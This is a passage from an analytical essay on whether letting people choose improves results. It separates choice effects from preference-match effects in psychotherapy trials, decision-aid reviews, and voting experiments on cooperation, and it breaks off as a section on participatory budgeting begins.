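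This design retains people who would otherwise leave a study. *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* cites a trial with 273 women in which the design raised total participation, though it probably made little difference to how many joined the randomized part. The drawback is selection, since families who insist on a treatment may differ from families who will accept either. Comparing the two groups therefore provides little evidence about the effect of choosing.

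In a *fully randomized preference trial*, patients state which treatment they prefer, and researchers then assign treatments at random regardless. Comparing patients who got their preferred treatment with those who didn't gives an estimate of the match effect, m. The design is common because it adds only one question to an ordinary trial. But it can't measure c, because patients don't choose their treatment.

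A doubly randomized preference trial can measure both the effect of choosing a treatment and the effect of receiving the preferred one. Patients are randomly assigned to have a choice or not, and those without a choice are then randomly assigned a treatment. If researchers record every patient's preference before the first randomization, they can compare patients who chose with those who had no choice and got either the treatment they preferred (*matched* patients) or the other one (*mismatched* patients).

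Suppose that 62% of the patients who chose recover, along with 60% of the matched patients and 45% of the mismatched ones. Then

m = 60 − 45 = 15 points,

c = 62 − 60 = 2 points.

Comparing everyone who had a choice with everyone who didn't would make choosing itself look much more helpful than it is. If half the no-choice group is matched to the treatment they prefer, the group's recovery rate is 52.5%, which is 9.5 points below the rate for choosers. Only two of those points come from choosing, and the other 7.5 arise because half the no-choice group got a treatment they didn't want.

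These subtractions are also valid only if the groups received the same mix of treatments. Suppose 60% of patients prefer psychotherapy to a drug, and the no-choice group has an even chance of getting either. About 60% of both the choosers and the matched patients will then get psychotherapy, so the estimate of c is fair. But only about 40% of the mismatched patients will get it. If psychotherapy works better than the drug, the estimate of m will be too high unless the researchers adjust for the difference.

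The matched patients have also stated a preference, so c here is the extra effect of getting to decide, beyond stating a preference. However, their preference doesn't affect their treatment, which is assigned at random.

### A trial in post-traumatic stress disorder

The trial that comes closest to this ideal is Zoellner, Roy-Byrne and colleagues' *Doubly Randomized Preference Trial of Prolonged Exposure Versus Sertraline* (2018). It enrolled 200 adults in Seattle and Cleveland who had chronic post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). It compared ten weeks of sertraline, an antidepressant, with ten weeks of prolonged exposure, a psychotherapy in which patients repeatedly recount the traumatic memory and practice facing situations they avoid. The researchers followed patients for 24 months after treatment.

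All the patients watched videos explaining how each treatment worked, how effective it was and what side effects it might have, then stated a preference. The researchers gave 97 of them a choice and assigned the other 103 at random. Among those with a choice, 61 took exposure therapy and 36 took sertraline.

Patients who received their preferred treatment were much more likely to lose their PTSD diagnosis by the end of the ten weeks. The *number needed to benefit* was 3.4, so about one more patient lost the diagnosis for every 3.4 who received the treatment they preferred instead of the other. Patients who received their preferred treatment also reported fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression. But the difference in improvement was not statistically significant on the trial's main outcome, an interviewer's rating of PTSD severity from 0 to 51. The average rating fell to 10.8 among patients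 who received their preferred treatment and 14.7 among those who did not.

The published comparison is between 149 patients who got their preferred treatment and 51 who did not. Of the 149, 97 had chosen it themselves, so the result mixes m with c. Zoellner and colleagues also compared the whole choice group with the whole no-choice group and found a number needed to benefit of 6.3, a difference of about 16 percentage points. They took this as a sign that simply giving patients a choice matters. But about half the no-choice group had received a treatment they didn't want, as in the invented example.

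Their published counts are detailed enough to work out the missing comparison:

| Group | Patients | Received exposure therapy | Lost the diagnosis by ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose their treatment | 97 | 63% | 71% |
| No choice, got the preferred treatment | 52 | 65% | 69% |
| No choice, got the other treatment | 51 | 41% | 41% |

The choosing effect is about 2 points and the match effect about 28, so nearly all of the 16-point gap between the choice and no-choice groups comes from the mismatched patients. The estimate of the choosing effect is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to 17 points. The trial was too small to rule out a choosing effect of 10 points, which would be well worth having, but it does rule out one anywhere near as large as the estimated match effect.

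### Did matched patients just get the better treatment?

By the end of treatment, 69% of patients who received exposure therapy no longer had a PTSD diagnosis, compared with 55% on sertraline, and they reported fewer symptoms of PTSD, depression and anxiety. Because more patients preferred exposure therapy, the matched patients received it more often. Zoellner and colleagues checked that education made no difference, and their model of the match effect on symptoms adjusted for the city where patients were treated, but not for which treatment they received.

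Exposure therapy was 24 percentage points more common among matched patients than among mismatched ones, and it raised the chance of losing the diagnosis by about 14 points. This imbalance would account for only 3 or 4 of the 28 points. Looking at each treatment separately leads to the same conclusion. The table shows the share of patients who lost the diagnosis, with choosers and matched patients counted together.

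| | Received exposure therapy | Received sertraline |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred exposure therapy | 74% of 95 | 37% of 30 |
| Preferred sertraline | 48% of 21 | 65% of 54 |

Within each column, people who got their preferred treatment did 26 to 28 points better. The columns still compare different kinds of people, since patients who preferred exposure therapy were more often college-educated and slightly less depressed. Delevry and Le (2019), in *Effect of Treatment Preference in Randomized Controlled Trials*, use a formula that deals with this:

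preference effect = ½ × [(AA + BB) − (AB + BA)].

AA is the average result for people who prefer treatment A and get it, and BB is the same for B. AB is the result for people who get A but prefer B, and BA is the reverse. Each treatment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does each kind of patient. Any general advantage of one treatment, or of one kind of patient, therefore cancels out. With the figures in the table, the formula gives

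½ × [(73.7 + 64.8) − (47.6 + 36.7)] = 27.1 points.

So exposure therapy's advantage doesn't explain the match effect on diagnosis in this trial. But patients may have preferred the treatment that was better for them. Someone who has already talked about her trauma with friends and found that it helped has a good reason to expect exposure therapy to work, and the researchers may not know this. Her preference would then be evidence about quality, q, as well as a source of extra effort. The formula can't separate these two explanations for the match effect.

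In either case, an optimizer would get better results by asking patients which treatment they prefer. If it had only the average results, it would give everyone exposure therapy, and by the rates in the table about 64% of patients would lose the diagnosis. If it gave everyone the treatment they preferred, about 70% would. One of the four groups behind this calculation has only 21 patients, so the six-point difference is a rough estimate.

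### How long the benefit lasted

At 24 months, 68% of patients who had received their preferred treatment were free of the diagnosis, compared with 49% of those who had not. The gap had narrowed from 29 points to 19. Some narrowing was to be expected, because patients who had not responded after ten weeks could then have the other treatment, which for mismatched patients was the one they had wanted. The researchers also offered free sertraline for up to two years to the 46 patients who had responded to it, and 42 took it.

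These figures are better evidence for a lasting match effect than for a lasting effect of choice. Self-determination theory predicts that c should be clearest after treatment ends, but the published 24-month results combine choosers with matched patients.

The results for quality of life were slightly different. *Effects of Treatment Preference on Health-Related Quality of Life* (Le, Doctor and colleagues, 2014) analyzed the same trial using the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that scores health on a scale where 1 is full health. The patients averaged 0.63 before treatment. Among those who took sertraline, patients who got it as their preferred treatment gained 0.226 more than patients who had wanted exposure therapy, and 0.198 more than patients who had simply been assigned sertraline. Among those who had exposure therapy, the corresponding differences were 0.042 and 0.007, neither distinguishable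 from zero.

Le and colleagues describe the comparison with assigned patients as the benefit of letting people choose. The comparison doesn't isolate c, because 30 of the 48 patients assigned sertraline had wanted exposure therapy. If getting the preferred treatment were all that mattered, the gap would be about 30/48 of 0.226, or 0.14. The actual gap is 0.198, which leaves perhaps 0.06 that choosing might explain. That remainder depends heavily on the 18 patients who were assigned sertraline and wanted it, and there is no similar remainder for exposure therapy.

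Any benefit of choice over a full year was small. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Prolonged Exposure Therapy Versus Pharmacotherapy and Treatment Choice* (2014), Le and colleagues measured *quality-adjusted life-years*, in which a year of full health counts as 1 and a year of poor health as less. Over 12 months, patients with a choice gained 0.010 more than patients without one, or less than four days of full health. The 95% confidence interval (−0.019 to 0.044) includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Le and colleagues conclude that offering a choice is probably cost-effective, mainly because patients with a choice cost about $1,800 less to care for. That saving could also be due to chance, and some of it may come from sparing patients a treatment they didn't want.

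### Resentment among people who are refused

The match effect might be a gain from getting the preferred treatment or a loss from being refused it. Trial researchers call the second possibility *resentful demoralization*, in which people who hoped for one treatment but received another lose heart, stop trying or leave.

Patients in the PTSD trial learned their assignment when a clinician opened a sealed envelope with them. Of the patients who did not get their preferred treatment, 25.5% dropped out immediately after randomization, compared with 4% of those who did. By the fourth session, 45% and 15% had dropped out, respectively. Patients who took sertraline without wanting it also averaged 62 milligrams a day, compared with 144 for those who wanted it.

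The patients who left at once had not tried the treatment, so they can't have been reacting to how it felt. They may have been angry or disappointed, but they may just as well have been unwilling to take a psychiatric drug or spend ten weeks reliving a traumatic event, in which case they would have refused even if nobody had asked what they preferred.

An optimizer needs to know which explanation is right. If resentment is the main cause, asking people what they want and then overruling them could do more harm than never asking. If unwillingness is the main cause, not mentioning the alternatives won't help, and the optimizer should find out early what people will refuse. Preference trials can't settle this because researchers ask every patient for a preference. They could test whether asking and then overruling is itself harmful by asking only a random half of patients what they prefer, then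 assigning everyone's treatment without regard to the answers.

Dropout also complicates the finding about diagnosis. Researchers often count patients who miss the final interview as not recovered, so dropout can lower a group's recovery rate even if those patients' symptoms improved. This might help explain why the match effect was clear for loss of diagnosis but not for interviewer-rated severity. Lower doses don't seem to explain much, since the final dose of sertraline was almost unrelated to symptom improvement.

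The value of m may also be larger in ordinary care than in trials. Everyone in the PTSD trial had agreed to accept either treatment, so it left out people who would not consider one of them. Those people presumably have the most to lose from a mismatch.

### Results across many trials

Delevry and Le pooled 23 fully or doubly randomized trials on mental health, pain and physical functioning. Patients who received their preferred treatment did 0.18 standard deviations better on average. The benefit was 0.23 for mental health and 0.09 for pain and functional disorders. This difference seems plausible, since psychotherapy, unlike a steroid injection in the shoulder, depends heavily on the patient's participation.

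For the doubly randomized trials alone, they estimated a preference effect of 0.27 and a choice effect of 0.14, and concluded that the opportunity to choose might itself be beneficial. Their choice effect, however, compares choosers with everyone assigned to a treatment, including the mismatched:

choice effect = ½ × [(AA + BB) − (A + B)],

where A and B are the average results for all patients assigned to each treatment.

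Suppose choosing has no effect, 60% of patients prefer A, and a mismatch lowers a patient's outcome by m whichever treatment is involved. Of the patients assigned to A, 40% wanted B, so the group's average is 0.4m lower than if all of them had wanted A. Of the patients assigned to B, 60% wanted A, which lowers that group's average by 0.6m. The formula averages the two shortfalls, which gives 0.5m however preferences are divided. With a preference effect of 0.27, mismatches alone would therefore produce a "choice effect" of about 0.135. The published figure is 0.14, so c would be close to zero.

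That figure comes from only four trials, and its confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.28. The trials also varied a good deal. In the largest, 887 women aged 60 or over with heart disease took either a group program or one they followed alone, and getting the preferred program made almost no difference to their health a year later (an effect of 0.05).

Delevry and Le left four weight-loss trials out of these averages because their results were so different. In one, people who chose between a standard and a vegetarian diet lost less weight than people assigned the diet they hadn't wanted. In another, 207 patients at a veterans' medical center either chose between a low-carbohydrate and a low-fat diet or were assigned one. After 48 weeks, the choosers had lost 5.7 kilograms and the others had lost 6.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

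The researchers who ran these trials suggested that people may eat more on a diet they like, that choosers may become overconfident, or that people may follow a plan more strictly when told exactly what to do. Delevry and Le suspect flaws in the design or conduct of the trial in which choosers did worse. But they decided to exclude the weight-loss trials after seeing the results, so the average of the remaining trials is more favorable to preferences than the evidence as a whole. The diet trials also show why a preference may be a poor guide to quality. A patient may prefer the more pleasant treatment, and what makes a diet pleasant can also make it less effective.

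### Staying in treatment and getting better

The more recent review by Johnson and colleagues covers depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Across 18 studies, people who chose their treatment or were matched to the one they preferred were less depressed afterwards, on average (d = 0.17). Across 17 studies, people who were neither given a choice nor matched had 1.46 times the odds of dropping out. If 25% of people who choose or are matched drop out, this odds ratio implies that about 33% of the others do.

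These averages combine fully randomized trials, in which nobody chose, with doubly randomized ones, so they don't isolate c either. There were too few doubly randomized trials to pool separately, but Johnson and colleagues list the results of each. Three out of seven found a benefit of choice for depression, and none of the three that measured anxiety found one. A trial on binge eating found no benefit. Uptake, meaning whether people came to the first session, improved more often, in three trials out of five.

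Counting trials this way is crude, because three of the seven depression trials had 60 patients or fewer and could easily have missed an effect of 0.17. But the largest, which offered 500 older adults cognitive-behavioral therapy or yoga for chronic worry, found no effect on depression. Like the PTSD trial, these studies gave some of the no-choice group a treatment they didn't want, so even the positive results may be due more to m than to c.

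Windle, Tee and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes*, pooled 29 articles on psychotherapy and other psychosocial treatments, with 5,294 participants. They reached a similar conclusion about dropout, which was 38% less likely among people who received their preferred treatment. These people also had a better working relationship with their therapist, by 0.48 standard deviations, but depression, anxiety, remission and even satisfaction with treatment did not reliably differ.

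The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because an effect of 0.17 is small enough to show up in one set of trials and not another. Both suggest that preferences affect whether people stay in treatment more than how well they are at the end. The PETRUSHKA trial of antidepressant choice showed the same pattern at eight weeks. Perhaps the people who stay only because they got the treatment they preferred are those who gain least from staying. Or the extra sessions may help these people, but there are too few such people to change the average much.

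Johnson and colleagues cite research on personalized treatment, in which clinicians or algorithms fit the therapy to a patient's symptoms. It improves results by between 0.14 and 0.22 compared with giving everyone the same therapy. On these figures, predicting which therapy suits a patient helps about as much as asking her which one she wants, which has an effect of 0.17. The two gains may overlap, since part of what a program predicts may be what the patient could have said herself, but an optimizer could use both kinds of information.

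Strength of preference ought to matter too, but only seven of the 30 studies in the review measured it. In one, people who more strongly preferred the treatment they received were more likely to start it and keep to it, but no more likely to become less depressed. In another, the strength of the preference made no difference to recovery.

### Patients against clinicians

In most of these trials, the alternative to the patient's choice is random assignment, which is not how any real optimizer works. In *Free choice of treatment content, support on demand and supervision*, Andersson, Käll and colleagues (2023) made a more realistic comparison, between patients' choices and clinicians' choices. They offered 197 adults with depression a ten-week online course of cognitive-behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful habits of thought and behavior. The course had 15 modules to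 choose from, on subjects such as panic and perfectionism. Half the participants chose their own modules, and a clinician chose for the rest.

Participants who selected their own modules did slightly better than those whose clinician, the optimizer here, selected for them (d = 0.26). In the notation used earlier, any advantage the clinicians had in quality was smaller than m + c. This comparison is the one that matters for deciding who should choose. It is less clear why the participants did better. Choosing may have made them work harder, or they may have been happier with the modules they got. They may also have known better than the clinician which problems troubled them most, in which case their selections had a higher q.

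This is a modest effect from one trial, and all the modules were reasonable treatments, so nobody could choose very badly. Johnson and colleagues report that the same trial found no benefit of choice for anxiety. Improvements largely lasted for two years across the trial as a whole, but this does not mean that the gap between the two groups lasted.

The trial also gave some participants control over when they received support. *Suicidal ideation following internet-delivered tailored CBT for depression* reports that people were separately randomized to weekly support from a therapist or to support on request, and that more people dropped out when they had to ask. A depressed person may be able to judge which module is relevant and still not get around to requesting help, much as employees who want to save put off joining a pension plan. A good optimizer might let the patient choose the content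 but keep the weekly message.

### Decision aids and shared decisions

Outside trials, few doctors assign a treatment at random or leave the patient to choose alone. Shared decision-making falls between the two, and patient decision aids are the best-studied way to support it. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviews 209 randomized trials, with 107,698 participants, that compared a decision aid with usual care. The trials covered 71 decisions, including cancer screening, heart treatments and joint replacement.

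Decision aids clearly improve people's understanding. Users scored about 12 points higher on 100-point knowledge tests and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Stacey and colleagues are moderately confident that aids help people make informed choices that fit their values. In 21 trials with 9,377 people, aid users were 1.75 times as likely to make such a choice as people under usual care. If 30% of patients do so under usual care, about 52% would with an aid.

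That result is more relevant to m than to c. It suggests that many patients under usual care end up with an option that doesn't suit their priorities, or decide without knowing enough to tell whether it does. An optimizer that relied on what these patients first said they wanted would often give them a treatment they wouldn't prefer if they were better informed. The PTSD trial reduced this problem by showing everyone the videos before asking which treatment they preferred.

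The trials of decision aids can't show whether choosing has an effect of its own. A patient with an aid learns more, thinks about her priorities, often talks to her doctor differently and may pick a different option, and any of these could change her health. A doctor can also hand over an aid and then decide alone, or share the decision fully without using one. Cochrane, which publishes the review, describes aids as one type of tool that can support shared decision-making.

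Across 22 trials, using an aid to give people a larger part in the decision had no detectable effect on how much they regretted it. The example of parents who had to decide whether to withdraw life support may raise the worry that involving patients burdens them with guilt, and this result offers some reassurance. But few medical decisions are as painful as that one, and an average across many kinds of decision could hide harm in the worst cases. Consultations took only about a minute and a half longer when doctor and patient used the aid together, and no longer when the patient had used it beforehand.

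The evidence is weakest on what happens after the decision, and Stacey and colleagues call for more research on whether people stick to the option they choose. The preference trials give some reason for optimism, since patients who get the treatment they want are less likely to drop out, and decision aids probably help more people get it. But better information can also lead people to decline a treatment, much as it made patients in the South Korean study less willing to be screened. If an aid mainly discourages people who would soon have stopped anyway, adherence will rise among those who remain without anyone becoming more persistent. Researchers would need to follow everyone they randomized, including the people who decided against treatment, to find out whether an aid improves persistence.

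## Does the same rule work better when a group votes for it?

A patient's choice of drug mainly affects her own results, but when a village limits how much water each farmer may take, every farmer's harvest depends on whether the others obey. Voting on the limit could therefore help in a way that a private choice can't, by leading farmers to expect more cooperation from one another. Economists use the term *dividend of democracy* for the extra cooperation that a rule produces when a group votes for it instead of having it imposed. They have looked for it mostly in laboratory games played for money.

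### A vote that a computer could override

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) used the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. The table shows the points players could earn in the paper's version, with and without a fine for defecting on a partner who cooperates. Fifty points were worth a dollar.

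| What the players do | Without the fine | With the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 50 each | 50 each |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 10 for the cooperator, 60 for the defector | 10 for the cooperator, 48 for the defector |
| Both defect | 40 each | 40 each |

With the fine, a player earns more by cooperating if her partner cooperates too. But she still gets only 10 points if she cooperates and her partner doesn't, so a player who cares only about her own earnings should cooperate only if she is at least 94% sure that her partner will.

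The players were 276 students at Brown University, in groups of four. They first played ten rounds without the fine, each with a random partner from their group, and cooperation fell from 32% to 7%. Then they voted on whether to have the fine for ten more rounds, and 53% voted for it. A computer decided at random whether to count each group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. Otherwise, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. Students learned whether their votes had counted and whether they would play with the fine, but not how many people had voted each way.

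People who vote for a fine may be more cooperative to begin with. The override method deals with this selection effect. Everyone voted, so the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way. The next table shows how many cooperated in the first round after the vote.

| | Fine, by vote | Fine, by computer | No fine, by vote | No fine, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 81.8% of 55 | 57.6% of 33 | 24.0% of 25 | 23.5% of 34 |
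| Voted against it | 41.2% of 17 | 41.9% of 31 | 14.5% of 55 | 3.8% of 26 |
| Everyone | 72.2% of 72 | 50.0% of 64 | 17.5% of 80 | 15.0% of 60 |

Supporters of the fine cooperated 24 percentage points more often when the vote had brought it in than when the computer had imposed it. Both sets of supporters got the rule they wanted, so the match effect cancels out and the gap is an estimate of the choosing effect, c. Among opponents, the source of the fine made no difference in this round.

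### Removing selection from the total

The gap between supporters doesn't show how much better the fine worked for whole groups. In groups that decided for themselves, cooperation was 72.2% with the fine and 17.5% without it, a difference of almost 55 points. But supporters made up 76% of the groups that adopted the fine and only 31% of the groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore calculated the fine's effect for each kind of voter and averaged the two effects, using the mix of voters in the groups that adopted it. When the group chose, the effect was

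0.764 × (81.8 − 24.0) + 0.236 × (41.2 − 14.5) = 50.5 points.

With the same mix of voters, the effect when the computer chose was

0.764 × (57.6 − 23.5) + 0.236 × (41.9 − 3.8) = 35.0 points.

Selection explains only about 4 of the original 55 points. Dal Bó and colleagues give the second figure as 36 and conclude that the fine's effect on cooperation was 40% larger when a group chose it democratically. If the second figure is 35, the effect is 44% larger.

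Groups that split two against two allow another check, since they had the same number of supporters whichever way the rule was decided. Over the last ten rounds, cooperation averaged 52% in the six tied groups that got the fine by vote and 44% in the five where the computer imposed it. With so few groups, that difference could easily be due to chance. A third of the groups that got the fine "by vote" had tied, and the computer broke the tie without telling them, so any benefit from voting must come from believing that the group decided.

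In a reanalysis, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, developed a method that doesn't require votes from the groups with an imposed rule. Using the 2010 data with some later sessions added, they found that 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents cooperated in groups that had voted in the fine. Supporters made up 75% of those groups but only 53% of voters overall. With the overall shares as weights, cooperation comes to

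0.53 × 80 + 0.47 × 40 = 61%,

compared with 48% under an imposed fine. The dividend is then 13 points (p = 0.04), where a simple comparison of the groups would have given 22. The method works only if members of a group vote independently of one another, which seems to have been true here.

### Adding up numbers for pay

The same reanalysis includes a new experiment that found no dividend from voting. At the University of York, 216 students spent 20 minutes adding sets of two-digit numbers and could browse the internet whenever they liked. They earned either a flat £8 or 25 pence for each correct answer. Some groups of three voted on which pay scheme to use, and a computer chose for the rest. Each student's pay depended only on the scheme and her own answers.

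Students whose group had voted for pay by the answer got 47.8 sums right on average, compared with 41.0 when the computer had chosen that scheme. This gap may not all come from the vote itself, because students who voted for pay by the answer were much better at the task under that scheme. Reweighting to account for this shrank the gap from 6.8 answers to 3.5, which could be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of as many as nine answers, so the experiment is only weak evidence that voting doesn't help in such tasks.

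Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that a vote may matter only when each person's result depends on what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a vote for the fine can persuade a player that her partner will cooperate, which gives her a reason to cooperate too. A student adding up numbers has no reason to care what the others in her group do.

Other work experiments are more favorable to voting. Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran, in *Disincentives from Redistribution*, found that a tax on earnings discouraged work much less when people had voted for the redistribution than when it was imposed. Kamei and Tabero (2023), in *Free Riding, Democracy and Sacrifice in the Workplace*, found that workers produced more per minute worked when they voted on a policy, whether or not they adopted it. They also spent more time shirking, apparently because working harder tired them. Total output did not fall,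 but an employer who cares only about output would gain little from the faster pace.

### Three ways a vote could raise cooperation

Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, review the experiments and describe three channels through which a vote could lead to more cooperation:

- *Selection*: groups with many cooperative members are more likely to adopt rules that support cooperation.
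- *Signaling*: by voting for a fine, people show that they intend to cooperate, and others who are willing to cooperate if their partners do will then follow.
- *Motivation*: having taken part in the decision makes people more willing to follow the rule, perhaps because they see it as more legitimate or feel more attached to the group.

Only motivation is a choosing effect in the strict sense, because it comes from having decided and not from what the decision reveals.

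Markussen and Tyran cite about two dozen papers that found a dividend from voting, eleven with mixed or statistically insignificant results, and a few in which voting did harm, especially among people who were outvoted. They conclude that the dividend is not a "stylized fact", meaning a regularity that economists can take for granted. Tyran reached this conclusion despite having helped run one of the best-known experiments in the dividend's favor.

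The review also suggests that discussion matters. In one experiment it describes, voting to play a cooperation game raised contributions only when people could also make unenforceable promises to each other. That fits signaling, since a promise can show a person's intentions more clearly than a vote can.

### Switzerland and China

Tyran and Lars Feld ran an experiment in Switzerland, published in 2006, using a *public goods game*. Each of three players decides how much of her money to put into a common pool. In the usual version, every token in the pool pays half a token to each player, so the group gains from a contribution but the contributor loses half a token. The players vote on a rule requiring everyone to contribute everything. The fine for breaking it is too small to make contributing profitable, so people who obey must have some other reason.

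Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation and Authoritarian Values*, report that the Swiss players contributed 64% of their money when the group had voted for the rule and 38% when it was imposed. They ran a similar experiment in China with 150 students in Beijing and 149 factory workers in Hubei province. Everyone played three versions, and contributions averaged 60% under an imposed rule, 50% when the group voted and 47% with no rule.

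In China, imposing the rule produced more cooperation than letting people vote, mostly because 63% of the groups voted it down. The rule worked about equally well when groups voted for it, with people contributing 59%, almost exactly what they contributed when it was imposed. China differed from Switzerland mainly in how well people responded to an imposed rule.

People contributed about 1 token less for every 10 they held when their group had rejected the rule than when there was no rule and no vote. The drop was larger among the rule's supporters, at 1.6 tokens out of 10. A supporter who saw the rule fail had learned that neither of the other members voted for it, and so had good reason to expect little from them. The signal sent by a vote can therefore reduce cooperation as well as raise it.

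Vollan and colleagues think that attitudes to authority explain why people responded well to the imposed rule. People who said in a questionnaire that they valued obedience contributed more under the imposed rule than with a vote. A one-standard-deviation difference in this attitude went with a change of about one token out of ten. Among people who valued obedience less than average, an imposed rule and a vote produced about the same contributions. This explanation is plausible and resembles the finding that some Asian American children worked hardest on puzzles they thought their mothers had chosen. But the researchers could not assign values at random, so people who respect authority may also differ in other ways. The factory workers also played alongside their usual workmates, which probably made them more cooperative.

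National culture is at best a rough guide to whether voting helps. Markussen and Tyran cite experiments in Uganda and Egypt in which elected leaders got better results than unelected leaders.

### People who lose the vote

A majority vote gives some people a rule they opposed, so the dividend could depend on how they react. In an experiment at the University of Mannheim, Gallier (2017, *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*) combined the Swiss game with the override method. The rule again required people to contribute all 20 of their tokens, with a 4-token fine for contributing less. When the computer ignored the votes, some groups learned whether a majority had supported the rule.

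On average, voting added about one token out of 20 to the rule's effect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gallier had expected voting to matter more with such a weak fine, since a strong fine gets people to cooperate whoever imposes it. The table shows average contributions under the rule in the first round after the vote.

| | Rule adopted by vote | Imposed, majority known to support it | Imposed, votes not revealed |
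|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the rule | 16.4 (79 people) | 16.9 (29 people) | 17.4 (29 people) |
| Voted against it | 14.7 (17 people) | 2.0 (4 people) | 9.8 (13 people) |

Supporters contributed about the same in all three cases. Opponents contributed far more when the majority had outvoted them than when the computer imposed the rule and they were told that the majority wanted it. Markussen and Tyran instead summarize the results as a gain among supporters canceled out by a loss among outvoted opponents. Gallier's figures don't support that summary, and Gallier also concluded in 2020 that people comply more readily with a rule they oppose if the majority has decided on it.

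The gain among opponents is statistically significant, but one side of the comparison has only four people. The outvoted opponents contributed about five tokens more than the 13 opponents who didn't know how the others had voted, a difference that could be due to chance. Opponents were also a small minority in the groups that adopted the rule, so even a large change in their behavior would barely raise the average.

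The override experiments differ on who responds to a vote. At Brown, supporters cooperated more and opponents at first did not. In Mannheim, only opponents seemed to respond. One possible reason is that supporters in Mannheim already contributed about 85% of their tokens under an imposed rule, which left little room for improvement. Only 58% of supporters at Brown cooperated under an imposed fine. A vote may increase cooperation most among people who want to cooperate but doubt that others will.

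### Larger groups and later rounds

Jensen and Markussen (2021) predicted in *Group size, signaling and the effect of democracy* that a vote would matter less in larger groups, and tested this in a prisoner's dilemma. According to Markussen and Tyran's review, voting helped in groups of two, four and ten, but it helped much less in the groups of ten, where the effect also faded sooner. Signaling can explain this, because in a pair the other person's vote reveals a good deal about one's only partner, while a majority among ten people reveals little about any particular member.

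If the effect keeps shrinking as groups grow, it could be negligible for a pension scheme with thousands of members. Markussen and Tyran say that researchers know little about whether it persists in large electorates. Most of these experiments more closely resemble a small team or a housing cooperative.

Few experiments provide much evidence about whether the dividend lasts. Markussen and Tyran report that it was stable or grew over time in most experiments with repeated votes. One of their examples is the Brown experiment, but those groups voted only once and then played ten rounds. After adjusting for which partners people met, Dal Bó and colleagues found that the vote raised cooperation among supporters by 20 to 32 points in every round, and by 26 in the last one. The estimates for single rounds are imprecise, but they show no sign of a decline. Among opponents, the effect rose from zero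 to about 30 points by the third round and faded after the sixth. The rise was apparently partly because opponents met supporters who were cooperating.

Cooperation held up better here than it usually does in such games, where it tends to collapse within a few rounds. But a session at Brown lasted just over half an hour, so it can show that the effect of a vote lasts beyond the initial novelty, but not that a town would still follow its water rules five years later.

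### If an optimizer imposed the rule the group wanted

Suppose an optimizer could predict exactly how a group would vote and imposed the winning rule without holding the vote. Any advantage from selection would remain, because the group would contain the same cooperative people. The optimizer might also preserve signaling by telling members how many of them wanted the rule. Motivation would be harder to preserve if it depends on the group making the decision itself.

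In 2009, Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions at Brown, with 148 new students, that come close to testing this. The computer overrode the votes in most groups and usually imposed the fine, but students also learned whether at least two or at most two of the four people in their group had voted for it. The comparison below covers only students who had supported the fine themselves.

| How the fine came in | Cooperated in the first round |
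|---|---|
| By vote | 82% |
| Imposed, with at least two known supporters | 63% |
| Imposed, votes not revealed | 58% |

Knowing that others wanted the fine accounted for only about 5 of the 24 points, and that could be due to chance. The remaining 19 points are the best estimate here of what an optimizer would lose by imposing a small group's own choice. The students who voted in the fine took part three years before those who learned how many people supported it, so the comparison wasn't randomized, but the two sets of students behaved similarly before the vote.

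Another result at Brown counts against signaling, though it is hard to interpret. Among supporters with math scores below the median on the SAT, a college entrance exam, 86% cooperated when the vote brought in the fine and 38% when the computer imposed it. Among supporters with higher scores, the figures were 77% and 76%. Dal Bó and colleagues reason that people with higher scores should be better at working out what a vote reveals, so signaling should have affected them more. These figures come from dividing already small groups in half, and a math score is a poor measure of how well someone reads other people's intentions.

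Part of the 19-point loss may come from holding a vote and then ignoring it. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei point out that having your vote overridden may feel different from never having voted. An optimizer that never asked for a vote would avoid this annoyance. In the York experiment, groups with an imposed pay scheme never voted, and the results showed no reliable benefit from voting, but the task was also different.

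The Mannheim results suggest that the optimizer's loss could be much smaller. Supporters of the rule contributed as much when it was imposed and they knew the majority wanted it as they did after a binding vote. But telling people what the majority wanted may have backfired with opponents, since the four who learned they were in the minority contributed very little. An optimizer that justifies a rule by announcing its popularity may mainly remind opponents that they didn't get to vote on it.

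An optimizer may get some of the benefit of voting without putting every rule to a vote. In Kamei's *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change* (2016), each participant played in two groups at once, with different partners in each. People who had successfully voted in a rule in one group also seemed to cooperate more in the other, where the rule was imposed. If that holds outside the laboratory, a manager who lets a team decide some of its rules could find its members more willing to follow the rest.

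## Do public projects work better and last longer when residents decide?

The students at Brown had to live with their rule for about half an hour, but a village that gets a new well has to agree on where to put it, then share it and pay for repairs for years. Governments and aid agencies often let residents make such decisions, hoping that residents know what they need and will take care of what they choose. The main worry is *elite capture*, in which influential residents steer a shared decision to their own benefit. A landowner might have the well dug in his yard and keep his neighbors out.

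Field studies, unlike the laboratory experiments on the dividend of democracy, can rarely hold the option fixed, because residents who decide often choose a different project or a different site. If results improve, the project may be better (a higher q), or people may be responding to getting what they wanted (m) or to having decided (c).

### A year of participatory budgeting

*Participatory budgeting* is a procedure by which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. The best-known version began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil, under a mayor from the left-wing Workers' Party. Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, describes the yearly cycle there:

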